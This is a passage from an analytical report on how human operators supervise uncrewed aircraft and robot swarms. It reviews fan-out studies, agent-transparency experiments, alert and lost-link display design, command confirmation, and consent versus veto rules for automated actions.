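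*Reverse to Advance* (2026) studies robot arms that sometimes need a person to rescue them. From measurements on a single robot, it calculates that ten arms would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long an arm might wait for help, and it proposes staggering the work and pausing any arm that needs rescue. Aircraft can also stagger their work, but a circling aircraft uses fuel, and one that has lost its engine can't pause at all.

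Faults often share a cause, such as jamming, a gust front or a software error present in every aircraft. An estimate that treats faults as independent and multiplies their small probabilities will then greatly understate the chance of two occurring within half a minute.

### The air traffic controller comparison

The Defense Science Board called it a fallacy to conclude that one operator can safely supervise many self-flying drones because one air traffic controller safely handles many aircraft. People who expect high ratios of drones to operators often make this comparison, which the Board said leaves out the pilots. When an airliner has engine trouble, the controller clears the airspace and the pilot deals with the engine. A drone's operator has to do both jobs, and may have to switch from watching dots on a map to flying a damaged aircraft in an unknown condition. The switch is harder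 the more closely the operator has been concentrating on something else.

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an experiment in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Participants performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace was slow or fast. Studies of air traffic control found a similar drop in performance beyond 16 aircraft. In both jobs the supervisor gave only high-level instructions and never steered, so a limit somewhere between 12 and 16 may apply even when the operator never has to rescue a vehicle.

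The Board's objection is weaker when a vehicle is cheap enough to lose, because nobody has to take over a failing drone if it will come down where it can't hurt anyone. Fan-out therefore also depends on the value of each vehicle, and a figure for small quadcopters doesn't apply to large reconnaissance aircraft.

### Twelve vehicles on IMPACT

A frequently quoted figure of 12 vehicles per operator comes from the IMPACT control station, whose operators direct vehicles by calling plays. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that one operator effectively managed a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. The software chose vehicles for each task, planned their routes and recommended courses of action, which left the operator with fewer and larger decisions. The paper's summary of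 the evaluation gives no workload scores and mentions neither failures nor jamming. Because the vehicles were simulated, the figure also leaves out the people needed to launch, refuel and repair real ones.

Other simulations have reached much lower numbers. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, cites a 2011 study of reconnaissance with four vehicles in benign conditions. The operator's workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and the mission suffered whenever somebody had to communicate. The paper also cites work on tracking targets in which a second vehicle improved results but three or more were hard to manage. These studies differ in their tasks and software, so they don't refute the figure of 12, but they suggest that it depends heavily on IMPACT's planning software and perhaps on how much communication the job requires.

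### More than a hundred vehicles in OFFSET

The largest numbers come from exercises with real vehicles. In DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, two industrial teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on US Army training sites. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Taranta and colleagues at Northrop Grumman had one user control the 174 vehicles mentioned earlier, 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots.

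The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, studied its operators more closely. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) give a plain yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The first waves of vehicles went out under a mission plan written in advance. After that, the commander issued orders such as "surveil this building", and software usually picked the vehicles to carry them out.

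The figure of 100 needs explanation. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) gives the design target and the fleet size, and Adams and colleagues give the counts for 16 November, when the plan was to send out every working vehicle at the start of the shift.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 250 | Vehicles that the system was designed for |
| 183 | Real vehicles in the team's fleet at the final exercise |
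| 91 | Real vehicles set out for one commander on 16 November |
| 74 | Different real vehicles that flew or drove in the first 35 minutes |
| 103 | Different vehicles sent out after the team had added 30 simulated ones |

These figures all exceed the number of vehicles moving at any one moment, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the scenario disabled many vehicles soon after they set off.

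To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Software turned these into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, with 60 or more counting as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 scores, about 3%, reached that level. But the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for the visual part of the score, taken from a model of a different task, supervising one aircraft. Watching a swarm is largely visual work, so the scores omit any peaks in what may have been the commanders' heaviest load. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system over four years, so the 3% describes experts.

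The exercise was more informative than most demonstrations because plenty went wrong. On 16 November, 16% of the scores showed overload while official visitors were watching, and the share dropped to about 5% after they left. The longest overload that day lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

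The longest such period in the exercise, four and a quarter minutes, came the next day. The radio network had failed repeatedly, hardly any vehicles were flying, and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated ones. Later in the same shift, in strong wind, some of the older drones crashed soon after launch, just when the commander's display had stopped updating. This suggests that a broken link can add more to an operator's workload than a hundred working vehicles do. One commander recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when the display lagged by half a minute or more.

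The commander was spared much of the work that limits fan-out elsewhere. Printed markers stood in for people, bombs and clues, and the drones' software read them easily, so the commander didn't have to judge whether a shape was a truck or a rock. The commander also had no live video to watch, because earlier trials had shown it was of little use over a weak network. Disabled drones flew back by themselves. When the commander had to handle vehicles individually, the advantage of the swarm disappeared. One commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose the vehicles, because it might launch a real drone next to the safety crew instead of a simulated one.

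Many other people laid out the vehicles, changed batteries, monitored safety in the field and ran the computer that passed on the commander's orders. One walked through the launch area with a radio device to "revive" disabled drones. Another told the commander which buildings to search. Adams and colleagues describe these jobs without counting the people, so the exercise supports a ratio of one commander to about a hundred vehicles but doesn't give the ratio of staff to vehicles, which matters more to an army deciding how many soldiers to send.

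### Live weapons and Ukraine

The ratio in live combat tests is much smaller. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, describes a 2026 US test in which one soldier supervised three small strike drones as they attacked separate targets at the same time with live warheads. According to the site, it was probably the first documented lethal attack of its kind. The soldier gave general orders, and Auterion's software on each drone let the drones share information and organise the attacks by priority.

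Three drones on a single strike hardly test fan-out. One order starts the attack, it ends quickly, and the drones don't come back, so the operator has few later problems. Chip.pl reports that a drone that loses its link will continue its task, but it doesn't mention any jamming or drone failure during the test. It also doesn't give the number of people who armed and launched the drones or kept the range safe. The test does show that the Pentagon was willing to put live warheads on drones that nobody was steering.

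Ukraine is the place to look for evidence of how many drones one soldier can supervise under real jamming. Chip.pl reports that drones with Auterion's software already carry out AI-assisted attacks there every day, but at the time of the US test the company still expected its swarm software to be first used in combat in the following months. Daily use of assisted drones shows that the guidance works under fire, but not that one soldier can supervise several. A fair count of the people needed to run a Ukrainian swarm would have to include those who plan the attack, prepare the drones and watch for the results.

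### Pilots who direct other aircraft

A fighter pilot who directs drones must also fly the fighter. If each drone has a neglect time of 180 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, it takes up a seventh of a person's attention. If flying and fighting take half of the pilot's attention, the other half is enough for three drones, not counting any time the drones spend waiting for the pilot. During a dogfight the pilot may have no attention to spare, and the drones would have to operate unsupervised until it ended.

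The evidence so far is consistent with one operator supervising a small number of vehicles, but it doesn't establish a limit. The German cockpit design for one pilot and four drones is still a mock-up and leaves out jamming. The US Navy's test of December 2025 showed that two real jets would respond to a simulated fighter's orders, but not how many jets a pilot can direct while under attack. The Navy's exercise of September 2026 was about transferring mission plans, so it adds little evidence on how many vehicles one operator can supervise. A useful trial would have a drone fail while the pilot was busy with an opponent, and record what happened to both the fighter and the drone.

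### Sharing vehicles between operators

Rebensky and colleagues argue that researchers have spent too much effort on the largest number of vehicles one person can handle, and too little on how people and vehicles can work together. The example mission supports this view. Two operators sharing eight aircraft is the same staffing level as one operator with four, but when two aircraft fail at the same time, each operator can handle one.

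Adams and colleagues had two commanders share control of the OFFSET swarm once, on the last day at Fort Campbell. One was responsible for the west of their area and the other for the east, and together they sent out 110 different vehicles. The commander whose workload the researchers measured stayed below the overload threshold throughout and felt that sharing had made the job easier. The other found it harder, because of the extra talk and because it was not always clear whose order had caused what happened near the boundary between them. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent.

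Sharing will therefore work better if each operator's screen shows what the other is about to do. Sharing also needs a quick handover. In the example, the second operator has 90 seconds to notice the alert from aircraft 2, take control and turn the aircraft away from the border.

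## What the operator needs to see during the mission

People who steer a vehicle keep track of it with little effort because they see how it responds to each correction. An operator supervising aircraft flown by software does not get this feedback and has little reason to look. After ten quiet minutes, the operator may not remember which aircraft was circling or how much fuel it had, and when an alert arrives, has to work this out again before deciding anything. Suppose an aircraft turns towards the border and will cross it in 90 seconds. If the operator needs 40 seconds to work out where it is and why it turned, only 50 remain to choose a response and send it.

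Researchers call this picture situation awareness, and many follow Mica Endsley in dividing it into perception, comprehension and projection. An operator might see two aircraft turn south (perception), realise that they are short of fuel (comprehension) and expect the search area to be empty in ten minutes (projection). A map with moving dots supports perception, but an operator can watch the dots without knowing what they mean. Reliable software makes the problem worse because operators seldom find anything wrong when they check it.

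Wright, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of complacency in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017). Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while also watching for threats and answering radio messages. A program called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of which were wrong. According to the summary in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), people who received only the recommendation were more complacent and chose worse routes than people who also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. They also reported more trust in the program. The reason was a few words long and did not raise perceived workload. The summary does not cover how quickly people responded when the software failed.

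A second experiment also gave participants information about the proposed new route. Reasons then helped much less, and when reasons were given, people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others. Reasons are most useful when they include information the operator can't already see.

### Three levels of information

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model sorts what a display can show about a machine into three levels. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory, partly from Endsley's three kinds of awareness (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). In the sample messages below, one of the four aircraft in the example mission has found something at minute 70.

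| Level | Question | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the machine doing? | "Aircraft 2 is circling a possible truck in sector 3." |
| 2 | Why? | "The shape scored 0.85, above the threshold of 0.8. The plan allows ten minutes of circling without approval." |
| 3 | What does it expect? | "Aircraft 2 will resume its search at minute 80. A third of sector 4 will probably go unsearched." |

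The third level includes uncertainty, such as "trees may hide a second vehicle". It is also the most useful level here, because the operator may care more about sector 4 than about one possible truck.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but a display can leave out one of the model's levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first and third may be enough when time is short. The operator of the aircraft near the border can act on "Heading for the border, crossing in 90 seconds" and learn about the faulty compass afterwards.

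The software's reasons matter more when the operator has information the software lacks. If planning software has routed an aircraft around a radar that the operator knows is out of action, the message "detour to avoid radar" shows the operator which assumption to correct. Without that message, the detour looks like a slow route.

Chen and colleagues aim for calibrated trust, so showing operators how an unreliable machine works should make them trust it less. They therefore judge a display by how often operators accept the machine's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. They also expected extra information to increase workload, because operators have to read it.

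### An experiment that found benefits without extra workload

Mercado and colleagues tested this expectation in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with help from a planning program. For each mission, the program proposed two plans and recommended one. In three of the eight missions, it recommended the wrong plan because it had not accounted for the commander's intent or for intelligence reports that the students could read.

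Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the factors behind the program's plans, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The third also showed what was uncertain, using translucent symbols and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

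*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, reports that participants accepted 87% of correct recommendations when the display gave reasons, 11 points more than with the basic display. They accepted 89% when it gave both reasons and uncertainty, but the difference between 87% and 89% was not significant. Each block contained only five correct recommendations, so the reasons improved about one decision in each block for every two people.

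Across correct and wrong recommendations combined, participants made the best decisions with the fullest display, with no rise in workload or response time. They also trusted the program more, although according to Bhaskara only when the display included uncertainty. The 2018 summary suggests that people come to trust a system that can recognise its own limits.

The program's high error rate probably contributed to these benefits. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been wrong in three missions out of eight, so they had good reason to read the explanations. Operators of a planner that fails once in a hundred missions might soon stop reading them.

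### The Army's experiment with 24 aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report dated November 2025, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the study, 24 qualified Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They turned off warning lights within five seconds, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balanced fuel between tanks.

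Software could take over any of the four jobs, which it did about as well as a novice or slightly better. It estimated the aviator's workload from a model of the tasks, without measuring the person. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the software moved to take over a job, and when it fell below a lower limit, to give one back. The researchers varied two features of this arrangement:

- With the transparent display, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's decision rules. With the opaque display, the aviator saw only the switches that showed which jobs the software was doing.
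- In voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour as a suggestion and the aviator decided. In forced handovers, the software moved the job by itself and the aviator could not overrule it.

In this 2 × 2 design, each aviator worked with all four combinations, in varying order, for ten minutes apiece. At intervals the simulator froze and the aviators answered questions that measured their awareness.

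| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, 0 to 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception, 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
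| Projection, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced comprehension, and that aviators did best with the opaque display and voluntary handovers. They recommend this combination as the default for Army aviation, with explanations shown only in training, in quiet periods or when the pilot asks.

The study's figures do not support its conclusion about workload. That conclusion rests on a statistical test that combines ten measures, including ratings, heart rhythm, pupil size and task scores. The test found a clear difference between the displays (p = .002), but it doesn't show which display was better. When the measures were tested separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays, and both averages were better with the transparent display. Self-rated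 workload averaged 61 with either display. The analysis had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and misreading the reversed scores could have made better performance look like higher workload.

The report also wrongly states that projection was better with the opaque display. The average projection score was 0.29 with the opaque display and 0.63 with the transparent one.

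Average comprehension was significantly lower with the transparent display (0.70) than with the opaque one (0.78). Most of the loss came with forced handovers, where comprehension fell by 13 points, compared with three points with voluntary handovers.

The type of handover had a larger effect. Average comprehension was 0.64 when the software decided and 0.84 when aviators chose, and the average radio score rose from 44 to 69. The combined workload measure did not differ significantly. One of the comprehension questions asked which jobs had been automated during the previous round, and people remember switches they have operated themselves. Part of the gain may therefore be memory for one's own actions, though knowing who is doing which job is also very useful in a cockpit. Perception fell from 0.64 to 0.56 when aviators chose, perhaps because decisions about the switches drew attention away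 from the instruments.

Vogl and colleagues also report that aviators trusted the software more when handovers were voluntary. The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference, so this claim depends mainly on where aviators looked. While the software managed the fuel, they spent about 13% of their viewing time on that task after voluntary handovers and 26% after forced ones. The researchers treat less checking as a sign of well-placed trust, but the software was set to score only 80% on this task, so some extra checking may have been sensible.

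### Why more information helped in one experiment and not the other

Without the claim about workload, the two experiments conflict less than their summaries suggest. The drop in comprehension still needs explaining, because other research has found that more information improves comprehension. In the experiment described in the 2018 summary, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasons better when its display also showed predicted outcomes, and their workload did not change.

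That experiment also suggests that a second job alone doesn't make extra information harmful. The aviators, however, had four jobs, and a warning light timed out after five seconds, whereas Mercado's participants had time to read before choosing a plan. When Stowers and colleagues repeated that experiment with a modified display, decisions again improved without extra workload, but people took longer to decide. A few extra seconds hardly matter when choosing a plan, but an aviator could miss a warning light while reading a panel for that long.

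Screen layout is a weaker explanation. The aviators' panel was separate from their tasks, but Stowers and colleagues also moved their explanations to a separate area, below the map, and people still benefited from them.

The kind of information probably matters most. Mercado's display showed vehicles and weather, which participants needed to judge a plan. The aviators' panel showed the software's estimate of their workload, which gave them no information about the lights, the radio or the fuel. The panel harmed comprehension most when handovers were forced, because the aviators could not use it to accept or refuse a change. None of these experiments varied the kind of information and the time pressure separately, so this explanation remains untested. Useful information can also have drawbacks. The 2018 summary cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy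 helped people classify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload.

Reviews mostly favour transparency. Bhaskara examined five studies and found that showing the system's reasons generally improved performance, but adding further detail sometimes reduced it. At least three of the five studies had an author who helped devise the three-level model, so they are not fully independent support for it. Later reviews and meta-analyses have linked transparency with more accurate use of automation, usually without slower decisions or higher perceived workload.

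Evidence from shipping supports the same conclusion. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance in this setting but not mental workload, and recommends showing operators the system's reasoning. Overall, the research supports giving operators information relevant to decisions they can make, with much less support for a panel that describes the software at all times.

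### What operators said about existing displays

Military displays have often lacked even the basic information an operator needs to act on an alert. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) draws on interviews conducted in 2012 with 27 specialists in uncrewed systems from the Navy, a military test site, a drone manufacturer and an Air Force training centre. Most had operated the vehicles or their sensors.

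According to the interviews, operators received alerts that carried little information and were not prioritized. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, received an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. If the aircraft was in a mode that puts speed first, it would soon correct itself. But the same alert appeared when the pilot had left the speed lever partly back to save fuel, and then the aircraft would not correct itself. The system already had the data to distinguish the two cases, but pilots had to look for it on other screens.

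Operators had found ways around such faults. They wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so that they could see whether a reading had changed, and they marked the indicators that most needed watching. These marks are good evidence that the displays lacked two functions operators wanted, a record of the starting value and a reminder of where to look. One operator said it felt as if 90% of training went on work-arounds, though that figure is only an impression.

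Cook and Smallman asked eight Air Force trainers what a future warning system should show. The trainers wanted to see the type and severity of a problem at once, but were willing to look up details such as its exact duration. The researchers did not ask them to choose between screen designs, because their own earlier work had found that experts' intuitions about displays are unreliable. The study is now old, and because it measured opinions, it can't show which display would lead to faster responses.

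### Deviations, alerts and reasons

With displaced transparency, the operator learns the plan before launch and during the mission mainly needs to see where events differ from it. If each of the four aircraft reports 20 values, a complete display has 80 numbers, nearly all of them normal. A better display shows each aircraft's expected and actual progress, and highlights a value only when it is outside its allowed range or heading that way. Suppose an aircraft should land with 40 minutes of fuel, and over ten minutes a headwind reduces the forecast to 36. At that rate the forecast will reach the 30-minute reserve in another 15 minutes. A trend line gives the operator that time to act, whereas a simple low-fuel alarm would sound only when the reserve had gone.

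Showing only deviations from the plan has two weaknesses. A blank panel could mean that all is well or that the monitoring software has stopped, so the display needs a small sign that the software is running, such as the time of the last check. The plan may also be out of date, so the software should flag new information that contradicts the plan's assumptions, such as a report that the trucks have moved.

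Even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose software checks each of four aircraft for faults once a minute for three hours and wrongly reports a fault in 2% of its checks. It will make 720 checks and raise about 14 false alerts. If there is one real fault, about 14 of 15 alerts will be false, and the operator will learn to dismiss alerts. Requiring two abnormal readings in a row would remove many of the false alerts, but it would delay the real one by a minute, which is too long for an aircraft 90 seconds from the border. Designers therefore need a different rule for each kind of fault.

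Ranking should depend on the time left to act and on the harm if nobody does. These are examples from the four-aircraft mission:

| Event | Time left | How the display presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 is heading for the border | 90 seconds | Interrupts with a sound and moves to the top of the screen |
| Aircraft 1 has found a possible truck | 10 minutes of permitted circling | Appears near the top of the list without a sound |
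| Aircraft 4 will use some of its fuel reserve | 15 minutes | Appears lower in the list, with a countdown |
| Aircraft 1 has finished a sector | No action needed | Goes into the log |

The order of alerts has to change as time passes. If nobody has looked at the possible truck after eight minutes, its alert should move up and interrupt the operator. But while the operator is dealing with the border, the display should hold back anything that can safely wait.

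Grouping reduces the number of alerts when several have the same cause. If jamming cuts off two aircraft, each may produce separate alerts for the radio, the video and the position. The display can replace all six with "Aircraft 3 and 4 lost contact within ten seconds; jamming likely". But this grouping could hide an engine failure. If aircraft 4 reported falling oil pressure just before it lost contact, the display should keep a separate alert for that aircraft.

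The display can usually show the software's reasons only when the operator asks for them, which saves space and reading time. But an operator who doesn't suspect a problem will not ask, as with the taxi speed at Edwards, so the display should flag deviations automatically and keep the longer explanation one click away. It should also show the main reasons automatically when the software asks the operator to choose a plan, since Mercado's participants benefited from seeing them then. None of the experiments described here compared showing reasons on request with always showing them, so this design is reasonable but untested.

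### Uncertainty and the age of information

Results on showing uncertainty are mixed. It increased trust in Mercado's experiment but did not improve awareness in the experiment with the squad's robot. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a vehicle management display based on the three-level model. People performed better when the display showed uncertainty, although they seemed to find it less usable. A designer who relied only on users' ratings might have removed a feature that improved their performance.

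The age of a report is one source of uncertainty, but showing it as a bare number may not help the operator. In the first convoy experiment, some participants received the reason for a route change and the age of the report, for example "Dense fog, 1 hour". They did about as badly as people who received no reason. The researchers suggest that the age was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and participants had to guess which.

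A better display shows how the age of a report affects the decision. If trucks can travel at 50 kilometres an hour, a sighting 30 minutes old should appear as the stretches of road they could have reached within 25 kilometres of the original point. A bridge will almost certainly be in the same place half an hour later, though its condition may have changed. Each kind of information therefore needs its own rule for when it becomes too old to use.

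The robot's display showed uncertainty graphically. A solid block meant that an event would use some of the robot's resources, and a half-transparent block beside it meant that the event might use more. Hazards with uncertain positions had a blurred area around their symbols. Such drawings are quick to read, but operators need to learn what they mean. An operator could easily mistake the blurred area for the extent of the danger rather than the uncertainty in the hazard's position.

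### The display during lost link

Lost link is the hardest case because everything on the screen about the aircraft is going out of date. The worst display leaves the last image and numbers in place, because a frozen image of an empty road looks the same as live video of one. When contact stops, the display should blank the video or clearly mark it, replace the aircraft's solid symbol with a hollow one at its last known position, and start a clock showing the time since contact was lost.

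It should then combine an estimate of where the aircraft ought to be, based on the plan, with an estimate of how far it could have gone if something went wrong, based on its speed. The table follows the third aircraft, which flies at 200 kilometres an hour and loses contact over sector 5 at minute 70.

| Minute | Where the plan puts it | Farthest possible distance | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|---|
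| 75 | Sector 5 | 17 km | "No contact for 5 minutes. Should now be searching alone." |
| 95 | Sector 5 or 6, depending on time spent circling | 83 km | Both sectors shaded; last known position marked with its time |
| 120 | Leaving the search area | 167 km | The exit point, and "Report due" |
| 130 | In contact again | 200 km | An alert: "Overdue. Sectors 5 and 6 may be unsearched." |

By minute 95 the circle of possible positions is more than 160 kilometres across, so the estimate from the plan is far more useful for everyday decisions. But that estimate is right only if the aircraft is still working, so the display should never draw it like a measured position. Fuel should also be marked as an estimate. The aircraft had 200 minutes of fuel left at last contact, and at minute 95 the screen should show "about 175, estimated".

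The operator can also use the clock to judge when silence is normal. At minute 95, contact is not due for another 25 minutes, and an alarm every few minutes would distract the operator from the other three aircraft. At minute 130, silence means that something has probably gone wrong, or that the jamming has spread to the exit point. The display should show whether other aircraft near that point have also lost contact, because that would make jamming the more likely cause.

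When contact returns, the stored messages may all arrive together. If the display lists them in time order, the operator has to read 50 minutes of routine reports to find the important one. The display should begin with the information that changes a decision: "Trucks seen at minute 80, now 40 minutes ago, heading north-east. Could be 33 kilometres away. A third of sector 6 unsearched." The hollow symbol should become solid only when a new position arrives, because the first messages received may be old.

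## Approving, redirecting and stopping the machine

An operator who sees an aircraft heading for the border still has to change its course in time. The operator can adjust the goal, give the vehicle another job, steer it by hand, approve or refuse something its software proposes, or abort. Each command crosses a radio link that may delay or lose it, and the operator needs to know how the vehicle responded.

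### What happens to a command after the operator sends it

After the operator clicks "send", the message leaves the station, the vehicle receives it, the vehicle's software accepts or rejects it, and, if it accepts, the vehicle changes what it is doing. A green tick on the screen could mean that any of these steps has happened. Suppose the operator tells aircraft 1 to leave a find and search sector 2, and its software rejects the order for lack of fuel. If the tick means only "received", the operator will believe that aircraft 1 is searching sector 2.

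When no confirmation comes back, the link may have dropped either the command or the confirmation. The operator will naturally send the command again, so commands should be safe to repeat. "Fly south" is safe, but "turn 30 degrees right" received twice produces a 60-degree turn. Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the two generals' problem. Over a link that can lose messages, no number of confirmations can guarantee that both sides agree, because the last one may not have arrived. Designers therefore have to decide what the operator and the machine should each do when a message is unconfirmed.

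Late commands can do more damage than lost ones. Suppose that at minute 84 the operator orders aircraft 3 to follow the trucks it is circling, and the ground station keeps resending the order until it gets through the jamming at minute 110. By then the trucks could be 25 kilometres away and the aircraft busy in sector 6. An expiry time on the order would prevent the aircraft from acting on it that late.

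| Intervention | What the interface must confirm | If the command is late | If it never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a goal | The new goal, and what the vehicle will drop to reach it | The vehicle may have used up the fuel or time it needs | The vehicle pursues the old goal |
| Reassigning a vehicle | The new job, and which vehicle takes over the old one | Two vehicles may do one job while nobody does the other | The new job goes undone |
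| Taking over by hand | Who has control, and that the hand controls match the vehicle's settings | Corrections overshoot | The autopilot must keep flying |
| Approving or refusing | The object, the action and the time limit that the answer covers | The scene may have changed since the request | A default set in advance decides |
| Aborting | What the vehicle will do instead, and whether it can still stop | The action may be over | The action continues unless an onboard rule stops it |

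The sequence of commands matters when an operator reassigns aircraft. If aircraft 4 is to relieve aircraft 1 over a find, the operator should release aircraft 1 only after aircraft 4 has arrived. Otherwise, the find is left unwatched if the command to aircraft 4 is lost.

Delay quickly makes it unworkable for an operator to take over by hand. With two seconds of delay each way, an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 200 metres between an event and the earliest possible correction, even if the operator reacts instantly. People also tend to overcorrect in these conditions. Over a slow link, it is safer to send headings and altitudes and let the autopilot fly them.

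A takeover can also fail. In April 2006 a Predator B drone of US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze and the pilot switched control to the one beside it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a lever used to adjust the camera on the second console was in the position that cuts off the engine's fuel when that console flies the aircraft. The checklist told pilots to match the levers before switching, but the pilot had not. A better console would have blocked the switch until the levers matched. In the experiment with Army aviators, people also understood better who was doing which job when they had chosen the handover themselves.

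"Stop" is ambiguous for most vehicles. A ground robot can brake, but an aircraft has to circle, climb or return to base, and a boat without power drifts. A missile in flight may only be able to turn away or destroy itself. The interface should have separate controls for cancelling a task, disabling a weapon and recalling a vehicle, because an operator who wants to prevent a strike may still want the aircraft to stay and film.

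### A decision with 60 seconds to spare

If a vehicle travelling at 50 metres a second needs an answer before it reaches a decision point three kilometres ahead, the answer must arrive within 60 seconds. The durations below are illustrative.

| Step | Duration | Time elapsed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the operator | 2 s | 2 s | 2,900 m |
| The operator notices it | 8 s | 10 s | 2,500 m |
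| The operator understands it | 15 s | 25 s | 1,750 m |
| The operator decides | 10 s | 35 s | 1,250 m |
| The answer reaches the vehicle | 2 s | 37 s | 1,150 m |

This leaves 23 seconds to spare. But if another request occupies the operator for 30 seconds first, the answer arrives after 67 seconds, which is seven seconds late, and the vehicle is already 350 metres past the decision point.

This risk is easy to miss if only the average wait is considered. Suppose such 30-second requests occupy the operator 40% of the time, and the new one arrives at a random moment. The average wait is six seconds, so the average answer arrives with 17 seconds to spare. But when the operator is busy, the remaining wait is equally likely to be anything up to 30 seconds. In seven cases out of 30, it exceeds 23 seconds, the longest wait that still allows an answer on time. About 9% of all answers are therefore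 late, even if no other requests are waiting.

A faster radio that cuts the delay from two seconds to half a second each way would save three seconds, but the answer would still be four seconds late. A clearer screen that cuts the time to understand the request from 15 seconds to seven would get the answer there with a second to spare. Sending the request a kilometre earlier would help more, gaining 20 seconds, as would slowing the vehicle to 40 metres a second, which gains 15. The time budget should also include the time the vehicle needs to turn or brake once it has the answer.

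### Consent and veto

If the operator answers late, the outcome depends on the default. Under consent, the software does not act until the operator agrees, so in the 67-second case the vehicle reaches the decision point and has to skip the action or wait. Under veto, the software goes ahead after a set time unless the operator objects, so in the same case the vehicle has already acted when the objection arrives.

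A system that needs the operator's consent can act no faster than the operator responds, while one subject to veto acts on schedule unless the operator stops it. To compare the errors under each arrangement, suppose the software proposes 100 actions, 90 right and ten wrong. The operator answers 80% of the proposals in time and judges 90% of those correctly.

| Result | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
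| Right actions carried out, of 90 | 65 | 83 |
| Wrong actions carried out, of 10 | 1 | 3 |

The two rules differ only in the 20 proposals that nobody answered in time, of which 18 are right and two are wrong. With these figures, consent is the better rule if one wrong action does more harm than nine right ones do good. Veto suits a decision to circle a rock, which adds ten minutes, while an attack on a vehicle that may be carrying civilians calls for consent. Missile defence is the hardest case, because a missile that gets through can kill as many people as a mistaken shot.

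The calculation assumes that the operator pays equal attention under both rules, which is doubtful. A busy operator can let the time run out under veto, and may approve everything unread under consent. In the second case, 72 right actions and eight wrong ones go ahead, which is fewer right actions and more wrong ones than under veto with an attentive operator. There is little experimental evidence. Cummings and Mitchell's small experiment included software that fired unless the operator objected, but its results concern workload rather than mistaken shots.

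Wilson and colleagues trace "management by consent" to 1991 work on aircraft automation. This approach required the pilot's involvement and so kept the pilot at least partly aware of what was going on. A person "on the loop", by contrast, is usually someone who could intervene but doesn't have to. Wilson and colleagues' objection to "human in the loop" also applies to "on the loop".

Consent also makes responsibility clearer on paper, because somebody approved a particular action. Under veto, silence may mean that the operator agreed, was looking elsewhere or never received the request. Designers can remove some of this doubt by starting the countdown only once the operator's station confirms that the request is on the screen. If the link is down, the countdown should not start, because the operator could not veto the action and the machine would in effect have full delegation.

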